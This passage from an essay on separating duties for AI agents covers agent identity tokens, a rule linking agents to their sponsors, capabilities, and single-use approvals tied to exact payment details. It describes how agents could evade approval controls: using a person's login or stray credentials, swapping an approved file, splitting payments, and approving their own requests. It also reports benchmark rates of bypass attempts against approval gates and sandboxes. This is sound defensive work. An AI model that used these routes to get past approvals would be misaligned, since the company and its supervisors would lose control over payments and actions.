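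6. When the ordering agent takes over, it sends that token and proof of its own identity to the login system. The new token still has Alice as the subject, but the ordering agent is now the outer actor and the assistant is nested inside. It can't include permissions that Alice's original authorisation lacked.

The check in step 5 stops another agent from using a code that Alice approved for the assistant. But Senarath's first version doesn't explain how an agent gets its agent token. It also says the login system "may" show the consent screen, which makes the screen optional even though the proposal's purpose is to record the user's explicit consent. In step 6, Alice may never learn that the ordering agent is involved, because McGuinness leaves each organisation to decide which agents may act for whom.

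### Where the proposals stood in late 2026

None of the proposed token formats was a finished standard. South's October 2025 paper for the OpenID Foundation called for delegation to replace impersonation, but warned that there was no clear way to reduce permissions at each step in a chain of agents. It also found that no popular protocol supported agents that work for a whole team.

Senarath's draft has since expired. McGuinness published the April 2026 version of the Actor Profile as an individual submission to the IETF, the internet's main standards body, not as a document of its OAuth working group. That version was due to expire on 1 November unless a newer one replaced it. Auth0 has nonetheless built the format into a product now in early access.

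Cloud providers can act without waiting for a standard. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* recommends a dedicated, tagged role for each type of agent and a company-wide policy that stops tagged agents from switching to roles meant for people. When an agent works for a user, an AWS service checks the user's token and issues a new one that identifies both the user and the agent, and the agent never takes on the user's credentials.

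NIST has endorsed separate identities without choosing a design. Its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, asked in the 2026 concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task, and how organisations should issue and revoke its keys. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the conference listing for Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

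In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* argued that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of whoever operates them. Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, continued that series of posts on 27 October. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still inviting comments in November and described a draft project description as a later step. ("SI", for super intelligence, is now NIST's term for AI.)

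The proposals disagree on three points that matter for separation of duties. The most basic is whether a token's subject field should name the user or the agent. AWS describes an alternative for customers of its Cognito login service that puts the agent in the subject field and the user in a custom field called onBehalfOf. A purchasing system that expects the user in the subject field would misread such a token.

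The sources also disagree on whether an agent may act without a user. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, require every agent to work under a delegation from a user. AWS and Auth0 support agents that act on their own. When an agent does so, the service has to use another record to find out who is responsible.

Finally, they differ on how far to trust the list of earlier actors. McGuinness treats it as background information that is only as reliable as the server that issued the latest token. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Krishnan, Lopez and Addepalli, 2026) proposes six formats for such a list. Three only declare who took part, and the other three also let the recipient verify it.

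### Treating an agent and its sponsor as one party

In the earlier purchasing example, Alice could approve her own agent's order because the system treated the two account names as separate parties. If the system records that one account belongs to an agent Alice sponsors, it can count the two as one party. Similarly, GitHub disregards a requester's approval of work they asked its cloud agent to do.

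A general rule also has to cover agents with several sponsors and agents that start other agents. Let $S(x)$ be the set of people behind $x$. If $x$ is a person, $S(x)=\{x\}$. If $x$ is an agent, $S(x)$ contains its sponsors and everyone behind any agent that started it. For a request $r$ whose token names $x_1,\dots,x_m$ as its subject and actors,

$$S(r)=S(x_1)\cup\dots\cup S(x_m).$$

If $r_1$ is the order and $r_2$ is the request to authorise payment for it, the system accepts $r_2$ only if

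$$S(r_1)\cap S(r_2)=\varnothing.$$

The same person must not be behind both requests. The system must also refuse any request that names an agent with no known sponsor. Otherwise, it would find nobody behind that agent and would never detect a conflict.

The table shows how the rule applies to the purchasing example. Alice and Bob each have an agent, and they share a purchasing assistant. Dana is a third member of the department.

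| Who orders | Who authorises payment | People behind the order | People behind the payment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's agent | Alice | Alice | Alice | Refuse |
| Alice's agent | Bob | Alice | Bob | Accept |
| Alice's agent | Bob's agent | Alice | Bob | Accept |
| An agent that Alice's agent started | Alice | Alice | Alice | Refuse |
| Shared assistant, for Alice | Shared assistant, for Bob | Alice and Bob | Alice and Bob | Refuse |
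| Shared assistant, for Alice | Bob | Alice and Bob | Bob | Refuse |
| Shared assistant, for Alice | Dana | Alice and Bob | Dana | Accept |

The rule catches the false second party in the first row and the shared assistant in the fifth, both of which passed the account test.

Under the sixth row, Bob can't approve the order, even though he may have had nothing to do with it, because he can give the assistant instructions and could have prompted it to place the order with Alice's authority. AWS stores each user's tokens separately, which keeps the assistant from using Bob's token in Alice's work but doesn't stop Bob's messages from influencing that work. If the company ran the assistant in sessions that shared nothing, it could register each session as an agent with one sponsor, and Bob could then approve Alice's orders.

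Under the rule, only the people behind the two particular requests count. Merging everyone connected to an agent into one party would be simpler but too strict. Alice and Bob, who share an assistant, would become a single party, so Bob could no longer approve an order that Alice had placed by hand.

To apply the rule, the purchasing system must identify everyone each agent can act for. A delegation token's subject is the user for that request, but the token omits a shared assistant's other sponsor. Ibrahim and Li describe a way to find the others. Their method follows all delegations from a user to agents, and from those agents to further agents, until it has found every agent that can act for that user. Repeating this for each user shows everyone each agent can act for.

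Ibrahim and Li designed their method to decide what an agent may do now, so it leaves out an agent once its delegation ends. Separation of duties also depends on past actions. Alice could have her agent place an order, then end the delegation and approve the payment herself, because the method would no longer link the agent to her. The purchasing system should therefore record the people behind each order on receipt, much as Sandhu's voucher keeps the names of those who handled it.

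The rule still lets two agents complete a purchase without a person, as the third row shows. A company that wants a person to decide can add another rule that blocks any approval whose token has an agent as its subject or an actor.

### When a service ignores the actor field

McGuinness recommends, but doesn't require, that services check whether the actor may use the subject's authority. Auth0 sends the fields that distinguish users from agents only to services whose administrators have enabled those fields. Many services may therefore keep reading only the subject, at least for a while.

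When Alice's agent uses a delegation token, such a service treats its request as if it came from Alice. If she then tries to approve the payment herself, the service finds her name on both steps and rejects the approval. A shared assistant that orders for Alice and approves for Bob still passes this check, just as it would with borrowed credentials.

If the agent has its own account, the same service lets Alice approve the payment. The Cognito format has this problem too, because it puts the agent in the subject field. **For a service that an organisation can't update, a delegation token is therefore safer than a separate account.** The organisation loses the benefits of identifying the agent, but the service doesn't treat Alice and her agent as two independent parties.

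### When the name isn't tied to a key

An ordinary access token works for anyone who holds it. Suppose Alice obtains a token that has Bob as its subject and Bob's agent as its actor. She can use it to authorise payment for her own order, and the payment will pass the rule because the order is attributed to Alice and the payment to Bob.

Tying the token to a key prevents this. The agent has a private key, and the token contains a fingerprint of the matching public key. With each request, the agent sends a proof signed with the private key, and the service checks it against the fingerprint. Alice would then need the agent's private key as well as the token. NIST recommends this kind of protection against token theft, but McGuinness's format does not require it.

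Even when agents use keys, only the agent making the current request has to prove its identity. The token may list the keys of earlier agents, but only as a record. Suppose the shared assistant passes Alice's order to an ordering agent that Dana sponsors. Bob's only connection to the order is that he sponsors the assistant, which is now the inner actor. A service that ignores inner actors would let Bob approve the payment.

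A service that reads the whole chain still depends on the server that issued the token. McGuinness warns that a server passing on a chain without checking it "launders unverified actor claims into a token bearing its own signature". Krishnan and colleagues propose verified formats meant to reduce this dependence.

### When one person runs many agents

If Alice starts ten agents with their own accounts, a system that treats each account as a separate party counts eleven. This is especially serious when a decision needs several votes. Ibrahim and Li, for instance, allow for delegations that take effect only after a set number of principals approve. If a payment needed approval from three of five accounts, and Alice's agents held three of them, she could approve it alone. Under the one-party rule, those three approvals would count as one approval from Alice.

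Separate agent identities restore the separation only if the company's records link every agent to the person it acts for. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi et al., 2026) studies open networks in which an attacker can register valid identities and copy models at negligible cost. Each agent in the attacker's swarm has a legitimate identity, so checking them one at a time doesn't reveal the swarm.

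Unlike an open network, a company controls who can register an agent, but it still has to stop Alice from registering one under a colleague's name. Clark and Wilson wanted two people to register each human user, and the same precaution would work for long-lived agents.

Having two people register every agent identity wouldn't work, because there are too many. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in businesses, which found 144 for every human one. Most of these presumably belong to ordinary programs, but short-lived agents will add to the number. Two people could instead register a type of agent and its permitted owners. The person who starts each new copy would then automatically become its sponsor.

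AWS recommends one role per type of agent, which could make separation harder to enforce. If Alice's and Bob's copies of an agent use the same role, the role's name doesn't show whose copy made a request, so the system also needs the user's name from the token or the session.

### When many identities run one model

Alice's agent and Bob's agent have different sponsors, so they count as two parties under the rule even if both run the same model with the same instructions. In that case, one misleading invoice could fool both. The purchasing system could not detect from the fields above that the agents share a model and instructions. The credentials that cloud systems issue to running programs have the same limitation, since they authenticate "the container and not the content", as Otsuka and colleagues put it.

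McGuinness's format allows extra fields, so a company could add the model's name and require the two agents to use different models. The gain would be limited because different models also share many errors. Ramil and colleagues also point out that an operator can secretly replace the model without changing the agent's identity.

The company can also guard against people who control both agents. Sandhu wanted no single programmer to be able to modify all the programs that handled a voucher. Similarly, if an administrator can rewrite the instructions of both Alice's and Bob's agents, the company should register that administrator as a sponsor of each. The purchasing system would then block either agent from approving the other's order, but Bob could still approve an order from Alice's agent himself.

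### When the agent can still use a person's login

An agent with its own identity can still use someone else's. Suppose Alice's assistant runs on her laptop, where she is already logged in to the purchasing system. If it orders goods through her login, the one-party rule still gives the right result, because Alice and the assistant count as one party. But if Bob also sponsors the assistant, the order is recorded under Alice's name and doesn't show Bob's connection to the assistant, so he can approve the payment.

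The rule that requires a person's decision is more fragile. If Bob's agent approves a payment through his login, the request has no actor field, and the system treats the decision as Bob's. A missing actor field is good evidence that a person decided only if the company has blocked the agent from using his login.

AWS's policy stops a role tagged as an agent from switching to a person's role. But an agent started in Bob's session on a laptop already has his role, which has no such tag, so the policy doesn't restore the separation. NIST says that agents with local user accounts can impersonate their users, and suggests running them in a sandbox, such as a tightly controlled container. A sandbox helps here only if Bob's login credentials stay outside it.

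NIST warns that an agent looking for a way to finish a task can find forgotten credentials that nobody meant to give it. Agents can also ask the user for a password through a Model Context Protocol feature for requesting more information, despite the protocol's warning against using that feature for sensitive data.

To get a delegation token, an agent submits a token that represents the user. If the purchasing system accepted the user's token too, the agent could also act there without identifying itself. Auth0's version prevents this by making the user's token valid only for the agent's own service.

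### Would an ordinary service account do?

Companies have run programs under service accounts for decades. Each account has its own name and permissions, and a company can record who owns it, which is all the one-party rule needs. Many of the proposals reuse existing technology. For example, AWS's agent roles are ordinary roles with a tag and a naming convention. NIST says the problems it describes have affected identity systems for decades.

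I think this objection is right for an agent that does one job for one owner, such as the one that matches invoices overnight. The company should record the owner and make sure the services involved apply the one-party rule, but it doesn't need a new kind of identity.

A service account works less well when an agent serves several people. If Alice and Bob share an assistant that has one, the account needs permission both to order goods and to authorise payment, so it fails the static condition by itself. Every request also arrives under the account's name, whether Alice or Bob made it. A delegation token identifies the user for each request and limits the assistant to what that user may do. A company could add the user's name to the service account's token, as the Cognito format does, but the result is a delegation token with the names in different fields.

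Many organisations don't even give each agent its own identity. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. AWS advises against sharing one service account among several agents because investigators then struggle to tell which agent acted.

Otsuka and colleagues go further, arguing that agents need identity systems designed from first principles because agents are easy to copy and hard to predict. NIST prefers to build on existing standards, and for separation of duties it has the stronger case. The one-party rule needs reliable names, a record of sponsors, and services that check both. McGuinness's format shows that existing tokens can hold the names. Copying an agent doesn't weaken the rule as long as each copy has a recorded sponsor. Unpredictability affects the quality of an agent's decisions,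 which a new form of identity wouldn't improve.

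## Can approval be tied to one action instead of to an account?

A separate identity shows which agent made a request, but the agent can still do anything that identity is permitted to do. A supervisor who approves a payment of £4,800 wants to allow only that payment. An approval can be limited in this way if it specifies the action it permits and stops working after one use. The idea builds on capabilities, the unforgeable references that some computer scientists have long preferred to lists of accounts.

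### How capabilities work

An access list stays with a resource and names the accounts that may use it, while a capability stays with its holder and points to the resource. Miller and colleagues explain that capabilities would have protected Tymshare's billing file. The customer Hardy describes could type the name BILL without any right to the file, but couldn't have given the compiler a capability for it without holding one.

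Capabilities also make it easier to treat each running program as a separate party. Access lists are hard to keep up to date when the parties on them come and go, so in practice everything a user runs counts as the user. Under a capability system, the clerk could start an agent with only the capabilities to read one batch of invoices and request payment for them.

Capabilities would protect less against a hostile invoice. Nobody needs permission to receive money, so a supplier can write any bank account number on an invoice. The agent needs a capability to request payments, and it could use that capability to request a payment to the account on the invoice.

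### Passing on less, but never more

The holder of a capability can narrow it before passing it on. Suppose Alice has a capability to place orders of any size. She puts it behind a small program that forwards orders under £500 and rejects the rest, then gives her agent a capability for that program only. The agent can add another limit before passing access to a second agent, but it can't remove Alice's limit because it never receives her original capability.

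If $P(c)$ is the set of actions that capability $c$ permits, and the holder adds a condition $\kappa$, the new capability $c'$ permits

$$P(c')=\{a\in P(c):\kappa(a)\text{ holds}\}\subseteq P(c).$$

Each further step can shrink the set or leave it unchanged, but never enlarge it.

Miller and colleagues use a forwarding program like Alice's to withdraw access. Alice can switch off the forwarding, which disables her agent's capability and every copy the agent has passed on. With OAuth, by contrast, cancelling one token may not cancel another that a program obtained in exchange for it.

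In the systems Miller and colleagues favour, a program can send a capability only to a program it can already reach. An administrator can therefore rule out two agents sharing rights by showing that no path connects them. The clerk's agent needs a connection to the supervisor's agent to send it requests, but that connection can be limited to data. The supervisor's agent can then receive a request but can't send back its right to approve. This requires a system that can distinguish capabilities from data, but most of the tokens that agents use today are strings of characters, which an agent can paste into any message.

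Some newer tokens at least enforce narrowing. Zhou and Zhang describe a scheme called CAPMAS, in which a holder can add limits to a token but cryptography prevents anyone from removing them. They also point out that a limit can fail even when every token is valid. For example, a system may lose the limit when it creates the token. A user might approve sending one summary to one person, but the system might issue a general permission to send mail. The mail server would then correctly accept a message to anyone.

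The other problem is that separate limits can add up. If an agent may buy one item and gives two other agents permission to buy one item each, neither exceeds its limit, but the company ends up with two items. Zhou and Zhang propose a shared record in which an agent reserves the item before buying it. Checking that an item remains and reserving it must be one indivisible step, or two agents could both reserve the last one.

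### Who used the capability?

A capability doesn't identify whoever uses it, which is a serious problem for separation of duties. Suppose a payment requires one capability to request it and another to approve it. The payment system can check that it received both, but not whether they came from two people. The assistant that Alice and Bob share might hold both. An access list at least gives the system two account names to compare.

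In *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems* (2007), Miller, Donnelley and Karp acknowledged that nobody had yet refuted this criticism, and that it had led some designers to reject capabilities. They answered it with a protocol called Horton, which records who is responsible when one party gives another access. Suppose Alice can use Carol's supplier list and wants to let Bob use it too.

1. Alice's software asks Carol's software to create a new access point for Bob.
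2. Carol's software labels the access point with Bob's identity and wraps it so that only Bob can open it.
3. Alice's software passes the wrapped access to Bob, but can't use it itself.
4. Bob's software unwraps it in an exchange that also confirms that it came from Carol.
5. Carol's log now attributes everything that arrives through this access point to Bob, and she can switch it off without affecting Alice.

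Alice could skip these steps and lend Bob her own access. Horton doesn't prevent this, but Carol would blame Alice for whatever Bob did, so Alice has a reason to use it. When an agent uses the clerk's login, the record will also wrongly show the clerk as the one who acted, but the clerk may not think of this as lending access.

Horton also depends on how it defines identity. Bob is whoever can open boxes sealed for Bob, so an agent with that ability counts as him. Miller, Donnelley and Karp add that Carol can hold Bob responsible instead of Alice only if she comes to believe that "Bob" isn't a pseudonym for Alice, which the protocol can't determine for her. Clark and Wilson wanted a careful registration process to settle the same question for accounts.

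Another reply is to build a lock that needs two capabilities and give them to different people, as in Needham's original argument. Horton's sealer and unsealer could serve as such a lock. The sealer puts something in an opaque box that only the matching unsealer can open. A company could seal the right to make a payment, then give the box to the clerk and the unsealer to the supervisor. If the payment program required both, each person would have to supply one.

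This lock proves that two separately issued items were used together. That proves two people took part only if the company gave the items to different people and neither person has since passed theirs on or let an agent use it. As with accounts, somebody still has to find out who has access to both.

### Approving one exact action

Approvals of agents' actions are often less specific than they appear. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most of the 15 systems it examined ask for approval of each command or call. But some tie approval to a tool rather than the literal command, and some let the user approve a whole session at once. Someone who approves the use of a payment tool hasn't necessarily approved a particular payee.

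A system can tie an approval to one action with a digest, a short value computed from the exact bytes that describe the action. Changing even one character changes the digest. The approval includes the digest, and the program that carries out the action recomputes it immediately beforehand. The program stops if the two values differ; otherwise, it proceeds and marks the approval as used.

*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) describes a similar control in an assistant for electricity-grid control rooms. Each approval token works only for one user, session, tool and set of arguments. It expires after a set time, and if two copies arrive at once, only one works. The log records the token's use and the action's completion separately, because an approved action can still fail. The same operator uses the assistant and approves its actions, so this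 control restricts the agent but doesn't separate duties.

### Testing a system with four roles

Jing built and tested a system in which each approval covers the exact bytes of the file that will run and can be used only once. The system divides an agent's work among four roles. A planner drafts each action. A gate applies fixed rules to allow the action, refuse it or send it to a person for approval. An executor checks the approval again and runs the action, and an auditor reviews the log.

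The gate is more like the programs Sandhu considered than like an approving agent. It returns the same decision for the same action and policy, and anyone can read its 17 rules in advance.

Jing's benchmark has 313 cases. The agent does legitimate work in 54 of them, attempts something openly dangerous in 74, and disguises a forbidden action in 122, which are called bypass attempts. Another 31 cases test tampering with an approved action or misusing an approval, and 32 test whether the system fails safely when part of it breaks. Jing ran the benchmark on eight variants of the system. The table gives the success rate of bypass attempts for five of those variants, excluding five bypass attempts that could never have run.

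| Variant | Bypass attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| The agent acts directly | 98.3% |
| A gate checks the text of each command | 43.6% |
| The full system, without a final check of the file | 30.8% |
| The full system, with that check | 30.8% |
| The full system, with the check and an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% |

The last step is a sandbox, which limits what a program can change regardless of what the approval gate has allowed. It cut the success rate from 30.8% to 7.7%.

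The final check of the file raised the share of tampering and approval-misuse cases that the system blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. It made no difference to bypass attempts because they don't involve changing an action after approval. An early version checked only the description of an action, so an agent could get approval, swap the file and run the substitute. In real runs, two of seven such swaps deleted a decoy file, and none did after Jing fixed this. Another version, which didn't limit approvals to a single use, blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse them. Making approvals single-use blocked all such attempts.

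Jing found these two defects and two others by running attacks, not by reviewing the design. One of the others was in the log, which lost 9.66% of the records when two programs wrote to it at once and 31.32% when eight did. The losses stopped when Jing added a lock that made the programs take turns. Separation of duties depends on such records because an approval might work again if the log loses the entry showing that it was used.

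Some of the figures come from a model of the sandbox. When Jing ran bypass attempts against the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 that could test it took effect. That rate of 7.6% is close to the modelled 7.7%, but they weren't the same five attempts that the model had predicted. A separate comparison gives better evidence of the sandbox's value. Of 88 attempts, 45 failed with the sandbox on and succeeded with it off, and none did the reverse.

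But the system also refused 6 of the 54 legitimate tasks (11.1%). The gate had allowed all six, but the sandbox blocked them because it let the agent write to fewer places. Matching the two sets of write permissions more closely might avoid some of these refusals.

### What if the model is just told to ask?

For comparison, Jing used the three models described earlier, which permitted 78.1% of dangerous operations when they had only an instruction to require approval. Bypass attempts succeeded 89.8% of the time with Claude Opus 5, 94.9% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 100% with GPT-6 Astra. The models were less likely to block legitimate work, doing so in one of 90 cases across the three.

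Jing's headline results treat a request for approval as if the agent had approved its own request, so a model that followed the instruction and asked counts as having permitted the operation. The figures therefore don't mean that the models would have run 78.1% of dangerous operations without asking anyone. GPT-6 Astra never refused anything, but it asked for approval in 32.7% of its decisions across all the cases.

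Jing scored the four-role system the same way, so the comparison is still informative, although the models judged a smaller sample of cases. The scoring suits an agent that can answer its own approval prompts. It is too pessimistic for a company where Bob answers them, and it means the experiment doesn't measure how much Bob's judgement would add.

The results have other limits. One researcher designed, built and tested the system, on one Windows computer. Software filled the roles that separation of duties traditionally gives to people, and Jing left collusion between agents out of scope. The experiments support putting the check outside the model and tying approvals to exact bytes, but they don't test whether two approvers would judge independently.

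### Who holds the real credential?

An agent that already has a credential for an action can take that action without approval. Three other designs from 2026 therefore give the credential to a separate program, which acts only when it receives a valid approval.

Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, call that program a custodian. The agent proposes an operation $o$, which specifies the action, its target, an expiry time and how many times the approval may work. The custodian issues a random one-time value $r$. The approver's own device displays the operation and signs

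$$\beta=H(\text{label}\,\|\,r\,\|\,H(o)),$$

where $H$ computes a digest, $\|$ joins values together and the label marks the signature's purpose. The custodian recomputes $\beta$ from the operation it is about to perform, so the signature doesn't fit any other operation, and $r$ prevents anyone from submitting the same approval again.

The custodian stores the credential in encrypted form, and the approver's device supplies the key to unlock it, so a thief who copies the custodian's storage still lacks the key. But the custodian doesn't make a decision of its own, so the approver is the only check on the agent's proposed action. The protocol also lets an agent be the approver. For separation of duties, a company would have to require that the approver be a person other than the agent's sponsor.

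In *Guarded Commits*, Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) tie the approval to a fixed record of the action, the evidence the reviewer saw, the version of the company's policy and the steps the agent's work went through. An auditor could use that record to check whether the supervisor had the delivery record on screen, which an ordinary approval log may not show, but not whether the supervisor read it. Bindschaedler and colleagues also note that coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands where they can access the user's credentials, so an agent could bypass the approval.

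*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a payment design from ChainIT, a company that sells identity and payment products, but gives no measurements. The design is the only one of the three that covers joint approval. In the paper's example, a finance director starts a $60,000 transfer, and company rules require a second approver above $25,000. The director and the second approver must both approve the same digest before the payment program receives single-use permission to pay.

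| System | What one approval fixes | What the company has to trust | Approvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jing | The exact bytes that will run | The gate, its rules and the log | One |
| Yu, Geng and colleagues | One operation, its expiry and number of uses | The custodian and the approver's device | One, possibly an agent |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | The result, the evidence, the policy version and the steps taken | The program that acts, the plan checker, the transaction manager and the log | One at each approval step |
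| Blackburn and colleagues | Every important detail of a payment | ChainIT's signing keys, its sources of evidence and the payment program | As many as the company's rules require |

### Does one approval per action mean too many approvals?

Tying approvals to single actions produces more requests, and people tend to read less carefully as requests pile up. A company may want to reuse an earlier approval when the same situation comes up again. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated from public records of past decisions that reuse under strict matching would have avoided only 0.9% of code change reviews and 16.8% of translation reviews.

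Approving a whole class of actions saves more effort, but its safety depends heavily on the class. When Bindschaedler and colleagues also skipped review of documentation-only code changes, the share of reviews avoided rose to 8.5%, and about 1% of the skipped reviews had ended differently from what the system assumed. Under a similar rule for apparently low-risk translations, about 63% of the skipped reviews had ended differently, generally because a person had edited the translation. Some of those edits may have been minor, but the rule clearly wasn't a good substitute for human review.

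As a compromise, the protocol from Yu, Geng and colleagues lets one signature cover a list of specific operations. A supervisor who approved twenty payments at once would probably give each one less attention, but the agent would still not have permission to make a twenty-first.

### A payment approval, field by field

Suppose the clerk's agent prepares the £4,800 payment and the supervisor must approve it. The approval fixes these fields:

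| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Payer | the company's main account |
| Payee | the supplier's name and bank account number |
| Amount | £4,800.00 |
| Invoice | the supplier's invoice number |
| Expiry | 17:00 today |
| One-time number | a random value, $n$ |

1. The payment program computes a digest $d$ of these fields.
2. The supervisor's device displays the fields, and the supervisor signs $d$.
3. Just before paying, the program rebuilds the fields from the instruction it is about to send to the bank and computes a new digest, $d'$.
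4. The program checks that $d'=d$, that the time is before 17:00 and that nobody has used $n$ before. It also applies the one-party rule, $S(r_1)\cap S(r_2)=\varnothing$, to confirm that nobody is behind both the request and the approval.
5. If every check passes, it marks $n$ as used and sends the payment.

The last check in step 4 still relies on identities, because the digest establishes only what someone approved. The company needs the signature and its records of sponsors to establish who approved it. Tying approval to one action therefore adds to the account-based control but doesn't replace it.

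| What happens | Does the money leave? |
|---|---|
| The agent changes the bank account number after approval | No, because the digest differs |
| The agent raises the amount to £48,000 after approval | No, because the digest differs |
| Two copies of the approved request arrive | Only once |
| The agent submits the approved request next week | No, because the approval has expired |
| A fraudster changed the supplier's account number before the request | Yes, to the fraudster |
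| The goods never arrived and the supervisor doesn't check | Yes |
| An agent can sign with the supervisor's key | Yes, perhaps without the supervisor's knowledge |
| The clerk and the supervisor collude | Yes |

The first row describes a common fraud, in which someone changes a supplier's bank details after a company has approved an invoice. Blackburn and colleagues point out that European payment rules already require a customer's authentication code to be specific to the amount and the payee. An approval protects against this fraud only if it specifies the account number. If it specified only the supplier's name and the program looked up the number later, Carol's agent could redirect the money by editing the supplier list before the lookup.

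If the wrong number is already in the list when the agent prepares the request, the digest protects the fraudulent payment from alteration. To catch this, the supervisor would have to notice the new number or confirm it separately with the supplier. Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't stop authorised people from being deceived or colluding.

Duplicate and split payments need their own controls. The agent might submit the same invoice again with a new one-time number, and a busy supervisor might approve both requests. The program can block the second request if it keeps a list of paid invoice numbers, unless the supplier has changed the invoice number. An agent could also split a large purchase into payments small enough to avoid a second approver. Each approval would be valid, so the program would have to keep a running total of payments to the supplier to detect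 the split.

If the connection drops and the bank doesn't reply, the program can't tell whether the payment went through, so it should ask the bank before trying again. Zhou and Zhang warn that an agent may respond to a timeout by changing its plan, for example by splitting the request or using another tool. The supervisor could then receive what looks like a new payment while the first is still on its way.

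None of these checks runs if the agent can pay by another route. For example, if the agent can use a browser in which the clerk is signed in to the bank, and the bank lets the clerk pay alone, the agent can pay without the supervisor's approval.
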